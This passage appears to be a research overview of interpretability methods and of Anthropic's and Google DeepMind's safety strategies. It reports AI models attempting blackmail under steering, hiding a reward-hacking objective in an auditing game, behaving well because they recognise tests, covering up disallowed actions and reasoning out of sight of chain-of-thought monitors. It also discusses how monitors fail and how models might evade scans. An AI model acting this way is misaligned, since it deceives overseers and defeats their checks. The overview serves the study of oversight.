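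The 2026 methods are less detailed. In April, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotion concepts, but didn't trace the full circuits around them. Steering the model along these directions changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved, for example by attempting blackmail. The researchers call these states functional emotions, without claiming that the model feels them.

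A month later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to describe an activation in ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from this text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. After training, the autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

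This objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code. But the explanations may be readable partly because both copies first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's speculative summaries of what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that starting with these summaries introduces unknown biases.

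They also repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the explanation at the line break, replacing a rabbit, "habit" and carrots with a mouse, "house" and cheese. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, but the intervention worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

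The verbalizer's worst limitation is that it confabulates. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes or recurred at neighbouring tokens. The researchers could only check claims about the text, so nobody knows how often claims about the model's reasoning, which people most want to rely on, are false. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes too much compute to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

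Attribution graphs can help check the autoencoder's explanations. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and that they influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

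### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is much cheaper and produces a ranked list of single tokens. For each layer, researchers measure how a tiny change in the residual stream at one token would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at all later ones. They average the results over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for all t′ ≥ t

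lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

Here h is an activation, t and t′ are positions in the text, and W is the matrix with which the model turns its final activations into a score for each token. The average measures what an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, rather than its effect in a single context.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested the lens on questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the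 time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

The team uses the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, but seems to matter far more than that share suggests. In a second experiment, the researchers represented each middle step without using the lens, then split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside part worked in only 6%. This is the paper's best evidence that the J-space takes part in the model's computation rather than only reflecting computation done elsewhere.

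Many tasks don't need the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 described a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

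So a behaviour that has become automatic might never show up in the lens. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its lists don't show how concepts relate to one another. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In October 2026 Anthropic published a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde, of its Fellows Program, and Lindsey. Their J++ lens fits separate matrices to different clusters of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at finding the middle steps of a model's reasoning.

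### Is it a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. It holds that the brain consists largely of specialised unconscious processes, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The team argues that the J-space has a similar function. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of swapping "France" for "China", which correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. But in the full test, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked poorly for numbers.

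Anthropic invited three commentaries, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Nanda reports a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens built from only 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. Tests across languages also worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step factual questions, swapping in the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the apparent reasoning may have been simple association. He suspects the questions were too easy.

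Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results. The Qwen results alone seem to support this less strongly than he suggests, because the tests of multi-step reasoning, the strongest part of the original paper, replicated least well. The replication is better evidence that the lens can find meaningful concepts in another company's model. Nanda takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace, and the paper did little to change his view of whether models are conscious.

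Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark. They think that being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace, so a machine could be conscious. They still see large differences between Claude and people, since Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and none of the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain. The J-space also seems to hold more than human working memory, with about 25 active directions compared with three or four items, though later analysis suggested that the 25 directions amount to about six distinct ideas.

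Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single, unified stream, let alone a workspace that connects separate modules as the theory describes. The lens selects directions that affect what the model says, so Butlin and colleagues think it would tend to find influential directions even if those directions had little else in common.

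They also separate access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to have it. The paper makes claims only about the first. One of its experiments shows why a model's descriptions of its own experience are hard to use as evidence of phenomenal consciousness. When they removed part of the J-space, Claude used flat, mechanical language to describe both its own experience and an imagined person waiting for bad news.

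Butlin and colleagues call the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but it raises their estimate only modestly. Scientists developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans. Any requirement that all humans meet, such as having a living body, would be present in both states, so the theory could easily have left it out.

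## How did interpretability become central to Anthropic's safety strategy, and has it delivered?

Anthropic funds interpretability research mainly because it expects to need a way to check whether a powerful model is safe without relying on how the model behaves in tests. In 2023 the company treated interpretability as one of several bets. In 2025 its chief executive announced a goal of using it to detect most problems in models by 2027. Interpretability has since helped with audits of new Claude models and investigations of real incidents, but these successes are much narrower than that goal. By December 2026 the team had turned towards work with nearer-term uses.

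### One bet among several

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic didn't claim to know which was right, and planned a portfolio of research that would be of some use in all three.

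Anthropic expected to make steady progress in the easier intermediate cases by improving its training methods, but it thought mechanistic interpretability was its best bet in "medium-hard scenarios". Measuring how safe a model is would also matter in the pessimistic scenarios, because the company would need evidence to persuade others to stop. It warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. If so, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about later ones.

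Olah posted a cartoon chart of the same idea on Twitter in June 2023. It shows a probability curve over how hard AI safety might be, on a scale from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous problem in computer science) in between. If the curve is wide, a portfolio of research makes sense, because work aimed at one level of difficulty could be useless at another.

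### Amodei's case for urgency

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave the research a much more prominent role. He argued that many of the risks of AI arise because developers can't see why their models do what they do. They therefore can't reliably predict harmful behaviour that they never intended. They also can't settle whether models will deceive people or seek power, because nobody has caught a model thinking such thoughts in real use. Amodei wrote that questioning the model doesn't help much, and compared it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

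He made a similar argument about misuse. Developers discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, only by trying them, but seeing inside the model might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also keeps AI out of some useful work, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

Amodei's long-run aim was a "brain scan" highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. He expected tests like this to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

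He was worried that the scan would come too late, since he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He made three recommendations:

- More researchers should work on interpretability, and companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI should put more resources into it.
- Governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He thought the methods were too immature for a law that made companies use them.
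- The United States should restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Democracies could then spend part of their lead on getting interpretability ready before they built the most powerful systems.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, on its current path, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that Anthropic was aiming for the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a goal it could miss without his forecast being wrong.

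By Amodei's own estimates, if powerful AI arrived in 2027, a reliable interpretability scan would come at least three years later. The lead he hoped to gain from export controls was only one or two years, too short to close that gap. His case therefore depends on partial progress being useful, and he argued that each advance improves the odds. He didn't specify how reliable detection had to be or how to count problems, so it's hard to say exactly what would meet the 2027 goal.

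### Finding a planted flaw

Amodei's main example of practical use was an auditing game, in which a red team gave a model a flaw and blue teams tried to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. The three blue teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective.

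The auditing game is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access to a model, but weaker evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams also had the training data. Amodei claimed only that some teams had used interpretability tools productively.

A later result separates the two better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. They did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the training data. But in both tests the flaw was certain to exist, while someone auditing a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

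### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known use of interpretability on a real model came later in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

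Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. The difference gave a direction for test awareness, which the researchers subtracted while the model ran:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activation, h′ is the altered version, and α is the steering strength. With this change, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

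That result was valuable because Anthropic would otherwise have had a perfect score that meant very little. But 8% isn't necessarily the rate to expect in ordinary use. The true rate could be higher, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness, or lower, because changing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers telling these effects apart a core difficulty of such work.

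The method was also very simple. A direction from one pair of prompts did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws the lesson that interpretability can have an impact without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

### Audits and incidents in 2026

Anthropic used newer tools in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report using their natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, which an auditor reading only the transcripts would have missed. The researchers corroborated the findings with independent methods because the autoencoders' output sometimes includes false details. These are case studies, though, so they don't give a detection rate or show how many problems the audit missed.

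The team has also begun to investigate misbehaviour outside planned tests. In his December 2026 statement, Lindsey mentioned cyber exploits that Claude and other AI systems had directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. He wrote that his team had invested significantly in finding the causes, and pointed to Anthropic's published investigations of recent cybersecurity incidents and of another incident during cyber testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Such investigations often require working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the context drove its decision.

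Nanda had made the case for this kind of work a year earlier. He thought that if a model put a serious security hole in important monitoring code, nobody would respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why, since the model might have been confused or might have acted deliberately. This is a more modest job than Amodei's brain scan because the investigators already know that something went wrong and need to explain one event rather than search a whole model for unknown problems.

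### The change of priorities in December 2026

Lindsey made the shift explicit on 3 December 2026. The team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science on how models think and generalise.

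Besides the incidents, Lindsey cites a problem with how developers usually monitor a model, which is mostly through its outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will see less of it in the transcript.

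Another reason is that developers need to anticipate how training will change a model's behaviour. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently in situations its developers did not test.

White-box monitoring, which tracks a model's activations as well as its outputs and written reasoning, could help with both problems. But Lindsey described improving, evaluating and deploying it as increasingly urgent, so it is still under development. A day earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) had similarly said of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The institute also warned that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

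Even a monitor that is highly accurate in tests may raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 transcripts contains deception, and a monitor correctly classifies 99% of both deceptive and honest transcripts. In a million transcripts, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 9,999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The monitor could be a useful filter if people or other models can check the alarms, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

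A commenter on Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* said that linear probes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, detect strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

### Google DeepMind's earlier turn

Anthropic's change resembles one Google DeepMind announced a year earlier. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that their team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". They now start from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal they can attempt on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

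Both teams wanted to take advantage of more capable models, which show safety-relevant behaviour that earlier ones didn't. But Google DeepMind also said publicly that it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and later concluded that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tasks, such as the comparison with linear probes, though it still rated the autoencoders highly for suggesting unexpected hypotheses.

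DeepMind argued that ambitious interpretability work was one bet among several and that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, but it didn't argue that the work should stop. That position is close to the portfolio approach Anthropic had described in 2023.

### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Nanda had already questioned the field's most ambitious hope in a 2025 essay, written partly in response to Amodei. A common argument, which Nanda used to believe, is that developers need interpretability to be sure an AI isn't deceptive, because a deceptive AI could fake its outputs perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal thoughts. Nanda edited the essay after publishing it because Amodei hadn't explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path.

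Nanda now thinks the argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. The available tools make errors, and superposition makes concepts hard to separate. Proving that something is absent is also very hard. If researchers understood 99% of a model and found no deception, the deception could be in the remaining 1%. He therefore doubts that interpretability will become highly reliable against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He hedges this forecast because large numbers of AIs doing research might find breakthroughs that people wouldn't.

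He still wants interpretability used alongside other methods, because its errors may differ from theirs. If two monitors each miss a tenth of cases and their errors are independent, only one case in a hundred gets past both. In practice the errors will probably overlap, but even a partly independent check is valuable.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood all but 1% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out whatever might contain the deception. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda added that the part researchers think they understand can also contain things they haven't noticed, for example in the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features.

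Nanda's argument has held up better than his ranking of methods. He would probably have put chain-of-thought monitoring ahead of interpretability for early powerful systems, but Lindsey's examples suggest that such monitoring is already becoming less effective. A reply to Nanda had predicted this, but favored safeguards that limit what a model can do, which don't require reading its reasoning.

### The defence of the ambitious programme

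Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead for a long time, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and thinks developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

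Gao disputes the claim that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs well. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests for now.

He sees real progress on those. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which have 64 channels each and over 1,500 in total. His team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is generous to his team, which trained new models to be easy to interpret. Nobody has made a frontier model this way.

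A critic replying to Gao thinks people can't fully understand AI systems because the systems contain too much detail for any person to hold. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Gao's supporters have a good argument, though, that developers who keep changing a model until a partial scan is clean may select for problems the scan can't see. Unlike a disease in an MRI patient, a model could learn to avoid the scanner. A deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause instead, although nobody has shown this on a model as large as Claude.

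Others object to judging science by its expected uses at all. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads has already led to better designs for some language models. Those designs improve performance rather than safety, and one person who replied to Nanda's essay worries that such discoveries will speed up AI development.

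A long-time sceptic drew the opposite lesson from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He called the outcome entirely foreseeable and said the ambitious approach had dominated for so long because of a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. The charge is partly unfair, since Olah was arguing for fallback goals in 2021 and Anthropic described a portfolio approach in 2023. But the method behind the most useful result of 2025 needed only two prompts and a subtraction, and the field could have tried more such methods much sooner.
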